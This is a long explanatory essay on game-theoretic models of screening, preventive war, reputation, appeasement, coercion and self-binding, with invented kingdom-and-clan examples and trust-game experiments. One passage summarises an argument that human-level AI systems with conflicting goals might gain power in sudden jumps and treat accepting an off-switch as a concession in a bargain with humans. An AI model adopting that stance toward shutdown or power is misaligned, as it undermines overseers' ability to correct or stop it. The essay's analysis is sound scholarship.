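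Yoder argues that retrenchment reveals most when a state does it early, from a position of strength. Both supporters and critics of retrenchment have treated it as a last resort for states already in steep decline. In the example, the kingdom can use what it learns only while it is still strong enough to contain the clan.

*The false peril of great power retrenchment* (Graefrath, 2024) challenges the usual objection to withdrawing, which is that rivals will exploit the opening. When the purpose is screening, though, it would be reassuring if a rival never exploited any opening, and a rival that did would reveal its intentions while the damage was still small.

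### Opposing a neighbour that has done nothing wrong

The stronger agent can also reduce what the weaker agent stands to gain by waiting. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that hedges by partly containing a rising one, without going to war. A hostile rising state then gains less from pretending to be friendly, because it will meet some opposition even if it cooperates.

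Suppose the kingdom keeps its garrison in the uplands but restricts iron sales to the clan and fortifies the port. These measures cost 2.5 and reduce what a hostile clan can take later to 1, which is worth 0.9 today. The fields are worth more now, at 1, so a hostile clan seizes them and the kingdom contains it. The table compares the kingdom's options.

| What the kingdom does | What a hostile clan does | What a benign clan suffers | Kingdom's average loss |
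|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts every quiet clan | Waits, then takes the port | Nothing | 8 |
| Contains the clan from the start | Can take nothing | Full containment | 10 |
| Withdraws from the uplands | Takes the uplands now | Nothing | 6 |
| Hedges against every quiet clan | Takes the fields now | Limited containment | 4.2 |

Hedging looks best here only because its made-up penalty is low. If the penalty were 5 instead of 2.5, hedging's average loss would be 6.2, and withdrawing would be slightly better.

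Hedging also has a weakness that withdrawing doesn't have in this example. If every hostile clan seizes the fields, the kingdom can be certain that a quiet clan is benign, so it would like to stop hedging and save the 2.5. But if hostile clans expect the kingdom to stop, they will go back to waiting for the port. Hedging can therefore last only if the kingdom commits to hedging even against clans it trusts, or if a few hostile clans stay hidden, which keeps hedging worthwhile.

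Suppose the kingdom can't commit to a policy in advance, and it would later lose 10 to a hidden hostile clan if it had hedged and 40 if it hadn't. In equilibrium, about 36% of hostile clans stay quiet, and the kingdom hedges against 96% of quiet clans. A quiet year raises the chance that the clan has goodwill from 80% to 92%. The kingdom then expects to lose 3.3 whether it hedges or trusts the clan, far less than the 10 it would lose by fully containing the clan.

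Similarly, in Yoder's model, cooperation becomes informative enough to dissuade the declining state from a preventive war (an attack meant to stop the other side from becoming dangerous later), even when the expected shift in power is large. But states with compatible goals still compete to some extent. In the example, nearly all benign clans lose access to iron, even though they would never have taken anything.

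The example also assumes that benign clans put up with this instead of arming out of fear, as they might in the spiral model.

### What history can show about screening

Before these articles, Yoder's 2013 dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, compared both methods with four historical cases. In two of them, Britain withdrew from the Western Hemisphere before it grew close to the United States around 1900, and the United States withdrew from Eastern Europe at the start of the Cold War. In the other two, Britain opposed a rising Germany in the 1890s, and the United States did not try to limit the Soviet Union's rise during the Second World War.

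The cases largely support his predictions. But they also suggest that leaders were mostly unaware that they could learn about a rising state's intentions by withdrawing or limiting their opposition. The rising state can respond to an opening whatever the reason for it, but the stronger state can hardly use information it doesn't know it has. Four cases also can't show how often screening would work if leaders tried it on purpose.

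A stronger agent can misjudge a rising one that offers an innocent explanation for not cooperating. In the 2026 article, Yoder notes that the Soviet Union attributed its uncooperative behaviour in Eastern Europe to insecurity and temporary military needs. A clan that took the uplands could likewise claim it only wanted a buffer against bandits. The kingdom would have to decide whether a benign clan might have done the same.

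### Small conflicts instead of large ones

In Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There*, the rising side can choose how fast to grow. It first decides how far to challenge the other side's position, which determines how much power will shift. The declining side then chooses a response, from doing nothing to full-scale war. The options in between, which Schram and Yoder call "hassling", are limited actions that slow the other side's rise.

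In their model, having responses short of war available prevents war and also makes restraint more credible. An invented example shows how. Suppose a hostile clan would gain 2 by building a border fortress, and a benign clan has no use for one. If the kingdom can respond only with a war in which the clan would lose 5, a hostile clan won't dare to build, so the kingdom can't tell it from a benign one. If the kingdom can instead disrupt the building work so that the clan loses only 1, a hostile clan still gains 1 overall, so it builds. The kingdom then has better reason to trust a clan that doesn't build, and it can deal with one that does without going to war.

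Milder punishment can therefore make restraint more informative, because hostile types are less afraid to show themselves. Schram and Yoder also find that letting the rising side make costly shifts in power can increase the two sides' combined benefit and even leave the declining side better off.

Their result depends on the assumption that only the rising side knows how far its goals match the other's. Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* studies a case where the rising side doesn't know how well its rival can hassle it through small conflicts, and so can't tell how fast it can grow without provoking a response. In this case, a rival that gets better at hassling can end up worse off because of how the rising side reacts. A stronger agent that plans to rely on small conflicts may therefore need to make its ability to fight them clear.

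### When the stronger side attacks even though nobody is hiding anything

Screening is useful if the stronger agent lacks information. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a deal to fighting, but one will later gain by breaking it.

Suppose two sides divide a good worth 1 today and another worth 1 later, and neither discounts the future. The stronger side would win a war with probability 0.8 today but only 0.3 later. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps everything from then on. If the stronger side attacks now, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

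Today's stronger side can get at most the whole good now without fighting, which is worth 1. Later, the other side will have a 0.7 chance of winning, so it can insist on 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, leaving at most 0.4 for today's stronger side. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to today's stronger side, and it attacks.

The weaker side expects only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from the war, so both sides would prefer a deal that gave the stronger side 1.6 in total and the weaker side 0.4. But to keep to that deal, the weaker side would later have to accept 0.4 when it could get 0.6 by fighting. It would have little reason to keep its promise once it had the upper hand, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

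Powell shows that bargaining breaks down in this way if

increase in what the rising side could get by fighting > what both sides save by avoiding war now

In the example, the rising side's value for war goes from 0.3 to 0.6, an increase of 0.3. The two sides would have 2 in total if they kept the peace and 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 if they fought, so peace saves them 0.2. The increase is larger than the saving, so the stronger side attacks. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.5 instead of 0.3, it could get up to 1.6 from peace and would have no reason to attack. Large, rapid shifts in power are dangerous because the rising side can't hand over enough today to make up for what it will take later.

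The stronger side's reason to attack depends on the assumption that the winner keeps everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that commitment theories of this kind don't explain how fighting solves the problem unless it destroys one of the sides. If the winner of today's war got only today's good, and the two sides still had to divide the later one, the stronger side would get at most 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 by attacking and would do better to keep the peace.

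### How little goodwill might be enough

In Powell's account, both sides want the good and each knows the other does, so the weaker side's past restraint makes no difference. The result changes if the weaker side might be benign. Suppose a benign weaker side would leave the whole good to the stronger side in both periods, while a hostile one would do so in the first period but demand 0.6 of it in the second. Peace is then worth 2 to the stronger side if the weaker side is benign and 1.4 if it is hostile. The stronger side prefers peace when it thinks the weaker side has more than a one-in-six chance of being benign.

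This fits Yoder's finding in the hedging model that a preventive war is rational only when the declining state already knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. But the one-in-six figure depends on the stronger side's chance of winning later. If it would have no chance, a hostile neighbour could demand 0.9, and the chance of goodwill would have to be above 44%.

Better information can also remove the last reason for peace. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria, a senior British official thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping to find one that would satisfy Hitler. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British became increasingly sure that none would. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary,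 Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler.

The concessions were a form of screening, and they revealed something about Hitler's aims. But Germany gained territory while the British were finding out, and Powell thinks that by then the two governments would probably have fought even without any uncertainty.

### When a concession is itself a source of power

Land such as a mountain pass can shift the balance of power when it changes hands. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights, the high ground Israel fought over in 1967. A state that gives up such a place will be weaker when the next demand comes.

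Fearon had shown that this needn't cause a war if each small concession shifts power only slightly. The rising side takes a little at a time, and at every step the other side does no worse by giving way than by fighting. War becomes possible if a single concession causes a sudden jump in power. In Fearon's model, even a small jump can lead to war when both sides are patient. Powell traces this to an assumption that makes the damage from war almost negligible over a long future. If war instead destroys a fifth of everything the sides are fighting over, a single concession has to increase the rising side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

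An advantage to striking first can cause a similar jump. Suppose two equal sides are dividing a good worth 1, war would destroy a fifth of it, and whichever side attacks first has a 70% chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to each side. No division leaves both content to wait, because each would need at least 0.56 and there is only 1 to share. A side that chooses to talk gives the other the chance to attack first, so its restraint shifts power against it.

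In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. He expects their power to grow, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power. He also cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument that AI systems could accelerate progress by improving other AI systems. Humans would then be like the declining state, unable to rely on a bargain that the AI systems might later be strong enough to rewrite. Some of the likely disputes would also be about power itself, so any compromise would change the balance between the two sides. For example, accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI systems, while being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities to keep the shift in power small. His argument assumes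 that AI systems will have conflicting goals and be able to act together, and he notes that bargaining models stop being useful if one side is so much stronger that it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

### The cost of staying on guard

A stronger agent may also attack a weaker one that it could deter, because deterrence is expensive. Most models of war include the damage from fighting but leave out the cost of the armies that prevent it. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if deterring a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove it.

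In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the forces the United States would need to deter a Soviet attack. He feared that the cost of maintaining them indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He wondered whether, in that case, the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

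Hedging has the same drawback on a smaller scale. If the kingdom has to spend 2.5 every year instead of once, it will have spent 25 after ten years on a neighbour that may never have meant it any harm. And if the remaining hostile clans are all waiting for the port, another quiet year gives the kingdom no more reason to believe that the clan is benign.

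## What stops the stronger agent from taking advantage?

A kingdom that decides a clan is harmless can stop paying for guards. It may also notice that it could take the clan's land. The clan's restraint doesn't stop the kingdom from taking the land, so the clan's safety depends on what the kingdom would lose by doing so.

### The value of future dealings

Suppose trading with the clan is worth 3 a year to the kingdom. The kingdom can instead seize the clan's goods, which is worth 5 that year, but the clan then stops trading for good and the kingdom gets only 1 a year. If d is the kingdom's discount factor, trading for ever is worth 3 / (1 − d), and seizing the goods is worth 5 + d / (1 − d). The kingdom does at least as well by trading when d is 0.5 or more. In general, it cooperates if

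discount factor ≥ (exploitation − cooperation) / (exploitation − breakdown)

where each word stands for what the kingdom gets in a year of that kind.

A very strong kingdom loses little when a clan stops trading or raids its roads. If the kingdom still gets 2.8 a year after cooperation breaks down, instead of 1, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises to 2/2.2, or 0.91. If it still gets 3 or more, it will not cooperate, however patient it is.

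Power therefore makes trust harder to sustain, even if the kingdom has never behaved badly. Suppose the clan thinks the kingdom's discount factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The clan should then expect half of all kingdoms to keep the peace if breakdown leaves them with 1, but only 9% if breakdown leaves them with 2.8.

The discount factor covers risk as well as impatience. A kingdom that counts next year's gains at 95% of their value, but sees a one in ten chance that the clan will move away before then, has a discount factor of about 0.86. That is high enough in the first case but not in the second.

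Even a future increase in power can end cooperation now. Suppose the kingdom's discount factor is 0.8, and both sides know that breakdown will leave it with 1 a year until the tenth year and 2.8 a year from then on. From the tenth year the kingdom would cheat, so the clan won't trade. In the ninth year the kingdom therefore has no later trade to lose, so it would cheat and the clan won't trade then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

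Several clans can protect each other if they all stop trading when the kingdom robs one of them. Suppose there are five clans, and the kingdom gets 2.8 a year from each after a breakdown. If it robs one clan, it gains 2 now but loses 1 in every later year. The discount factor required to deter robbery then falls from 0.91 to 0.67. But if the kingdom has enough soldiers to rob all five at once, it gains 10 instead of 2, and the required discount factor rises back to 0.91.

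All these figures apply only if the clan really would stop trading. If the clan depends on the kingdom's salt, it may come back and accept worse terms, and the risk of a breakdown in trade won't deter a kingdom that expects this.

### A reputation for resisting

A clan might solve this problem by resisting once, at a loss, to discourage later demands. In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten used the example of a chain store facing a series of local competitors to show why this is hard to justify in theory. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) explains his argument and proposes a solution.

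In Selten's game, a competitor decides whether to enter the chain's market in one town. If it enters, the chain either accepts it or starts a price war that hurts both. The game then moves to the next town. Kreps and Wilson note that in their version the analysis is the same if a single rival has repeated chances to enter, so we can treat the kingdom as the competitor and the clan as the chain. Suppose the kingdom has 20 chances to demand a piece of land, with these payoffs each time.

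| What happens | Kingdom | Ordinary clan |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdom demands nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Kingdom demands land and the clan gives way | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kingdom demands land and the clan fights | −0.5 | −1 |

On the last of the 20 occasions, there is no later demand to prevent, so an ordinary clan gives way, and the kingdom knows it will. On the nineteenth, fighting can't affect what happens on the twentieth, so the clan gives way then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier occasion, so the kingdom demands land all 20 times and the clan never fights, even though it seems obvious that the clan should fight the first few demands to scare off the rest. Selten called this a paradox because he expected well-informed people to ignore the argument.

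Kreps and Wilson add a small doubt. Suppose the kingdom thinks there is a 10% chance that the clan is stubborn, meaning it would rather fight than give way whatever happens later. In their equilibrium, the kingdom now makes no demand on any of the first 17 occasions.

An ordinary clan would fight on those early occasions if the kingdom tested it. Giving way would prove that it wasn't stubborn, and the kingdom would then take land at every later opportunity. The clan loses 1 by fighting, but fighting keeps the kingdom away, which is worth 2 each time. The kingdom expects both ordinary and stubborn clans to fight, so it leaves the clan alone.

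By the eighteenth occasion, an ordinary clan has few later occasions left to protect, and it would fight only a third of the time. The chance of a fight is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, so the kingdom expects to gain 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and makes its first demand. If the clan fights, the chance that it is stubborn rises from 10% to 0.1/0.4, or 25%, and the kingdom becomes less sure about making another demand.

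A much smaller chance that the clan is stubborn protects it nearly as well. At 1%, the clan is safe on the first 14 occasions instead of the first 17. With these payoffs, halving the chance exposes the clan to only about one more demand, so a peaceful record that halved it would do little harm. A single concession would do much more harm because it would reduce the chance to zero.

The kingdom also learns nothing about the clan's stubbornness in rounds when it makes no demand. After 17 such rounds, it still puts the chance that the clan is stubborn at 10%. A long peace is therefore not evidence that the clan would give in to a demand.

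This protection depends on the kingdom having no reputation of its own to defend. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson make each side unsure whether the other is the stubborn type. Both may then fight, each hoping the other will give up first, even though it is almost certain from the start that fighting will hurt both in the short run. A kingdom with many neighbours may be in this position, since they are all watching to see whether it backs down.

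### When giving way makes sense

The clan in this game can fight as often as it likes. If each fight uses up warriors, a fight that shows courage also makes the next fight harder.

Suppose a clan owns a meadow worth 1 and a well worth 4, and has enough warriors for only one battle. One neighbour wants the meadow, and another will seize the well if the clan has no warriors left. If the clan fights for the meadow and wins, it loses the well and ends up with 1. If it gives up the meadow, it keeps its warriors and the well, and ends up with 4. The concession needn't damage its reputation, because, as Treisman (2004) points out in *Rational Appeasement*, no type loses reputation by appeasing if all types do.

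Treisman applies this reasoning mainly to the stronger side, a central government that demands payments from several local groups. The government lacks the resources to fight all of them, so it asks less of the more aggressive ones, which Treisman calls "anticipatory appeasement". In every equilibrium where the groups pay what it demands, the most it can get from a group is lower when fighting would hurt that group less. This holds even if the government fights an early challenger to show its resolve.

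Suppose the kingdom can punish only half of the clans that refuse to pay tribute. A farming clan would lose 6 in a fight and a mountain clan would lose 2, so on average, refusing would lose the farmers 3 and the mountaineers 1. The kingdom can therefore demand up to 3 from the farmers but only 1 from the mountaineers. Its limited army protects the mountaineers better than the farmers, although the farmers may be just as friendly and differ only in having more to lose.

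Treisman compares the British Empire with Habsburg Spain. Selective appeasement seems to have slowed the British Empire's break-up, while Spain hastened its own decline by defending its reputation whatever the consequences. The comparison fits the model, but the two empires differed in many other ways, so it can't show how much either policy affected its empire's decline.

So Kreps and Wilson's advice to fight early and Treisman's advice to sometimes give way suit different situations. A weaker agent whose strength recovers quickly can resist even small demands. One that can fight only once should save its strength for what it values most, so a stronger agent that sees it give up a meadow shouldn't assume it will also give up the well.

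### Victims who expect another demand

Strong states often threaten much weaker ones to make them give something up, and the weaker states often refuse. Political scientists call these compellent threats, unlike deterrent threats, which are meant to stop a state from doing something. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes the refusals to the damage that giving in does to a target's reputation.

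Suppose a clan would lose 3 in all by fighting, and the kingdom demands a field worth 2. The clan would hand over the field if that settled the matter. But it thinks giving way would make another demand 40 percentage points more likely, and it would lose 4 if that demand came. That adds 1.6 to the expected loss from giving way and brings it to 3.6, so the clan fights.

A kingdom that understood this could demand a smaller field, worth less than 1.4, or pay the clan more than 0.6 for the larger one. In Sechser's model, even a target that cares about its reputation will give way if the stronger side compensates it enough. War happens when the stronger side underestimates what the target fears. If the kingdom puts the clan's loss of reputation at only 0.5, it expects the clan to give up the field and lose 2.5 rather than fight and lose 3, so the clan's refusal surprises it.

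Sechser argues that military strength makes this mistake more likely. Strength can also make giving way more damaging to the weaker side's reputation, because a strong state can always make another demand. If the kingdom were weaker and giving way raised the chance of another demand by only 20 percentage points, the clan would lose 2.8 by doing so and would hand over the field.

His historical example is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. The Soviet government demanded Finnish territory and offered other land in exchange. Finland refused, despite having a far smaller army, and the Soviet Union invaded. This fits the theory, since the Soviet offer wasn't enough to make up for what the Finns feared. But we can't tell from one case whether Finland refused because of that fear or for another reason, such as a belief that the Soviet Union was bluffing.

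A threat like Schelling's "stop or I'll shoot" includes a promise to spare a target that obeys. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that more power makes the threat easier to believe but the promise harder to believe. Its remedy is a reputation for restraint, which gives the stronger agent a selfish reason not to exploit a neighbour that has complied. If it exploits that neighbour, the next one has less reason to comply.

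A target may resist for reasons other than fear of later demands. *Coercion and Provocation* reviews cases in which threats seemed to make the target more determined, and explains them by honour as well as reputation. It also considers whether the target was determined all along and the other side had misjudged it. A kingdom that had mistaken quietness for weakness would be especially likely to make this error.

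### Do cheap threats fail?

In her 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain offers another reason why strong states struggle to get their way. She asks why the United States had so little success with compellent threats after the Cold War left it without an equal. Sechser summarises and criticises her answer in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*.

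Chamberlain argues that the United States made war too easy to wage. It replaced conscripts with volunteers and contractors, used precision weapons and drones, shared the work with allies, and borrowed money instead of raising taxes. When war demanded more sacrifice, only a government that cared a great deal about the dispute would risk threatening it. Now a government that cares little can threaten war too, so a threat is weak evidence of how long it would keep fighting. According to her case studies, Saddam Hussein and the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi both thought the United States might "drop a few bombs and go home".

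If she is right, a stronger agent that reduces its losses from war will win wars more easily but have to fight more of them, because weaker agents will stop giving way to its threats.

Sechser doubts the evidence. Chamberlain finds that American threats worked 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, but she has only 11 cases from the first period and 8 from the second. If the true success rate had never changed, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

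Sechser also disputes three of her six Cold War successes. In 1953 Secretary of State Dulles supposedly made a secret nuclear threat to end the Korean War, but there is no evidence that it ever reached China. In 1970 the American fleet supposedly scared off Syrian tank forces, but it had moved into the Mediterranean mainly to deter the Soviet Union, and mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks. In 1972 North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after heavy American bombing, but it had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier. Without these three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%. Sechser calls them ambiguous rather than clear failures, but that is enough to make the original difference unreliable.

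Sechser disagrees with the theory. If the United States could use force with little sacrifice, he argues, an enemy would have no reason to doubt that it would do so for as long as necessary. He thinks the problem is that force still requires too much sacrifice. Even if the United States can bomb a country with little sacrifice, it can't occupy one that way. In 2011 President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so Gaddafi had good reason to think that American commitment was limited. Sechser thinks American signals have become too clear, because a government that takes great care to avoid casualties shows how much they bother it.

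In Sechser's account, a weaker agent is safest from demands that the stronger one could enforce only by a long occupation, and less safe when the stronger one wants something it can seize or destroy from a distance.

### Can the stronger agent bind itself?

A stronger agent that wants to avoid resistance could limit its own ability to take advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies this problem for the United States, which might be the first country to develop AI systems that outperform people at most mental work. Some writers think such systems could give it lasting dominance over every rival. Patell and Guest consider this very uncertain, but worry that rivals who believed it might start a preventive war while they still could.

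In the model, State A may be restrained or aggressive, and only State A knows which. A restrained state gains nothing by using its power against State B. A first sends a signal, and B then either attacks or waits. If B waits, A becomes dominant and decides whether to use its power against B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aggressive kingdom would gain 10 by dominating a clan and the clan would lose 8, while each side would lose 2 in a war now. The clan attacks any kingdom that sends no signal. The table shows what each kind of kingdom gets if the clan believes the kingdom's signal and waits.

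| Signal | Restrained kingdom | Aggressive kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the clan attacks | −2 | −2 |
| Gives up 1 immediately | −1 | 9 |
| Gives up 6 immediately | −6 | 4 |
| Will lose 6 if it dominates the clan | 0 | 4 |
| Will lose 10 if it dominates the clan | 0 | 0 |

An immediate sacrifice doesn't show that a kingdom is restrained. Restrained and aggressive kingdoms would both give up 1 to avoid a war, but only an aggressive one would give up 6, because it is buying time to become dominant. A restrained kingdom would rather face the war. A large sacrifice could therefore be a sign of aggression.

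Tying hands works if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination, as with the treasure the clan left at the abbey. With a penalty of 10, both kinds of kingdom make the promise and keep it.

The hard part is finding a penalty large enough to deter the stronger country. Damage to a country's reputation matters because other countries can punish it later, but a dominant country may no longer need their cooperation. This is an extreme version of the trading kingdom's problem, in which a breakdown in cooperation could leave the dominant country no worse off than before. A sum of money that seems enormous today might also be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

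Patell and Guest therefore consider penalties that don't depend on anyone's goodwill. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and that country could destroy them if the United States broke its word. This has an advantage over depositing money until a fixed date, because an aggressive government could wait until it got the money back. But a dominant United States might seize the chips by force unless the host country destroyed them quickly enough.

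Another idea is to build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to be sure that these weapons made up most of the arsenal, that nobody could remove the restriction, and that the owner couldn't fake an attack to unlock them. Laws could also help, but they may have gaps. One American bill would have required consultation with Congress before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a short strike by automated weapons. Patell and Guest call the technical schemes speculative and say that the United States is very unlikely to accept them at present.

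Intentions can also change as power grows. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may want more once they can have it. If p is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive after gaining dominance, Patell and Guest calculate that its rival will hold back only when

p ≤ cost of war now / loss from being dominated

For the clan, the limit is 2/8, or 25%. If domination would destroy the clan, a loss of 40, the limit would be 5%. The formula assumes that a state which turns aggressive will always use its power, but a penalty of 10 would still deter it as long as domination was worth no more than 10. Changing intentions are therefore most dangerous if power makes leaders want domination so much that the penalty no longer deters them.

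The task is easier when rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose the clan sees a 50% chance that dominance is possible, a 60% chance that the kingdom would achieve it if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the kingdom would then abuse it. The overall risk of abuse is 15%, below the 25% threshold for attacking, so the clan waits even without a promise. If dominance were certain, the kingdom would have to cut the 50% chance of abuse at least in half to prevent an attack.

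In this model, an aggressive kingdom accepts the penalty only because the clan could otherwise start a war that hurts the kingdom. If the clan were too weak to do that, an aggressive kingdom would refuse the penalty, while a restrained one would lose nothing by agreeing to it. The clan could then learn something from the kingdom's answer, though perhaps not much from a refusal, because even a kingdom with no wish to dominate anyone might refuse a penalty that a false alarm could trigger.

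## How do people and animals read restraint in experiments?

In the models so far, the kingdom updates its beliefs correctly and cares only about its own gains and losses. People in laboratory games often do neither. They will give up money to punish a greedy stranger, and they can stay suspicious of a partner who has just behaved well. A stronger agent with human leaders may therefore respond to a quiet neighbour differently from the kingdom in the examples.

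### What else could the other side have done?

In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way; if not, both get nothing. The proposer has most of the power, because the responder can only accept or refuse. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders reject the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered.

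A responder who cared only about the amounts offered would treat identical offers alike. Falk and colleagues conclude that a dislike of unequal outcomes can't fully explain why people punish unkind treatment. Responders also care about which alternatives the proposer rejected, perhaps because these show what kind of person made the offer.

For example, suppose half of all proposers are fair and half are greedy, and a responder receives an offer of 3 coins out of 10. The numbers in the table are invented.

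| What the proposer could offer | Who offers 3 | Chance that a proposer who offers 3 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 | Only greedy proposers | 0 |
| Only 3 | Everyone | 0.5 |
| 1 or 3 | All fair proposers and one in ten greedy ones | 0.91 |

A kingdom could judge a clan in the same way. Suppose the clan grazes its sheep on one of the kingdom's fields. The clan will look greedy if the kingdom thinks the clan had plenty of grass at home, and considerate if the kingdom thinks the clan could have taken the whole valley. The kingdom will misjudge the clan if it is wrong about the clan's options.

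The trust game is closer to a stronger agent judging a weaker one. The first player can give money to the second, which increases the total, but the second player alone then decides whether to share the gains.

*Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* reports that 21 of 33 second players (64%) cooperated in one such game. In a control game, where the other person had made no trusting move, only 8 of 24 "dictators" (33%) cooperated when given a similar choice. If the trusting move made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

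McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, used a different control. In one version of their game the first player could choose whether to trust, and in the other the rules required trust. The second player had the same power in both. According to *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*, the pattern was essentially the same, so second players were kinder to first players who had chosen to trust them.

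A clan that keeps the peace only because the kingdom's army leaves it no alternative is like a first player who had to trust. Full deterrence prevents the kingdom from learning about the clan's goals. These experiments suggest that it may also weaken the kingdom's wish to treat the clan well, since the kingdom doesn't feel that the clan has done it a favour.

Voluntary trust was still risky, since 12 of the 33 second players in the first game kept the gains for themselves. But a third of the dictators were generous to someone who had done nothing for them, so a weaker agent may receive some kindness it did nothing to earn. The second players also had nothing to fear from the people who trusted them, and a kingdom that worries about an attack might be less generous.

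A clan's response to bad treatment may not show how it would respond to good treatment, either. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* challenges the idea that punishing unfairness and returning kindness come from the same preference for fairness. If they are separate, a clan that fought over a harsh demand won't necessarily return generosity, and a clan that quietly accepted harsh terms might have been a loyal partner on better ones.

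### Power that someone has but doesn't use

An agent can show restraint only if it could have acted. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, compared two groups, people who couldn't punish a partner and people who could but chose not to. They recruited 238 students at the University of Bonn, and each played once, for money, with an anonymous partner.

One student in each pair was the investor and the other was the trustee, and both started with 10 units of money. The investor could send any amount to the trustee, and the experimenter tripled it. The investor also said how much of the tripled sum the trustee should return, but the trustee could return less or nothing.

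In the first experiment, 24 pairs played this game. Another 45 pairs played a version in which the investor could announce in advance that the trustee would lose 4 units for returning less than the investor requested. The trustee knew whether the investor had made this threat or had passed up the chance. The investor had a small power to punish, while the trustee had the final say over most of the money.

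The results were quite different from what we would expect if everyone were selfish. In that case, trustees would return nothing without a threat and at most 4 units with one, so investors should always threaten.

| Average for each group | Investor couldn't threaten | Investor could threaten but didn't | Investor threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 24 | 15 | 30 |
| Amount the investor sent | 6.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
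| Amount the trustee returned | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of the tripled sum that the trustee returned | 40.6% | 47.6% | 30.3% |
| What the investor ended up with | 11.3 | 13.8 | 9.2 |

Investors who made threats ended up with less than the 10 units they would have kept by sending nothing. A third of the trustees they threatened returned nothing, while every trustee whose investor could have made a threat but didn't returned something.

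Investors who made no threat also sent more money, so their trustees might have been repaying a bigger gift. Fehr and Rockenbach adjusted for how much each investor sent and asked for, and estimated that the threat itself reduced the amount returned by about 4.6 units. This is fairly convincing even though investors chose whether to threaten, because the trustees knew nothing else about their anonymous partners and so couldn't have been responding to some other difference between them.

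The first two columns of the table are more relevant to a weaker agent's restraint. The trustee faces no threat in either column, and the main difference is whether the investor could have made one. Trustees returned a larger share to investors who could have threatened them but didn't, which suggests that people give some credit for unused power. But the gap is only 7 percentage points, the groups had 15 and 24 pairs, and the article's significance tests don't cover this gap because they compare threatening with not threatening.

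If unused power does earn credit, a clan that hides its army gets none, because the kingdom doesn't know that the clan could have attacked. But an investor who passed up the threat could not bring it back later, so the trustee had no reason to worry about it. A clan that leaves its weapons unused this year still has them next year, so the kingdom may feel more alarmed than grateful.

### Why did the threats backfire?

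The effect of a threat depended on how much the investor asked for. Returning two-thirds of the tripled sum would leave both players with equal amounts. When investors asked for no more than that, a threat reduced the share that trustees returned from 43% to 35.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When investors asked for more, a threat reduced it from 60.1% to 22%, and 46% of the threatened trustees returned nothing.

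Fehr and Rockenbach think trustees accepted threats that seemed fair but resented threats that investors used to get the larger share. Another explanation is that a threat makes people calculate which choice leaves them with more. Suppose a trustee has 30 units, the investor asks for 24, and the penalty for refusing is 4. The trustee keeps 26 by returning nothing and 6 by returning what the investor asked for. If the investor asks for only 3, the trustee keeps 27 by returning them and 26 by returning nothing. This explanation also predicts that threats attached to large demands would fail most often.

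In *When Punishment Fails*, Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005) note that researchers have proposed both intentions and incentives as explanations, and they designed an experiment to measure how much each matters. The difference matters to a kingdom that wants a clan's cooperation. If resentment is the problem, the kingdom should ask for less or explain why its demand is fair. If the clan is only weighing incentives, a bigger punishment might work.

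Two-thirds of the investors made the threat even though it left them worse off. Fehr and Rockenbach wondered whether these investors had failed to foresee how trustees would react. In a second experiment with 50 pairs, they showed the investors how trustees had behaved in the first. Thirty-four of the 50 still threatened. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that these investors wanted to punish cheats and were prepared to lose money to do it. A wish to play safe wouldn't explain the choice well, because in the first experiment only investors who threatened ever got nothing back in this version of the game.

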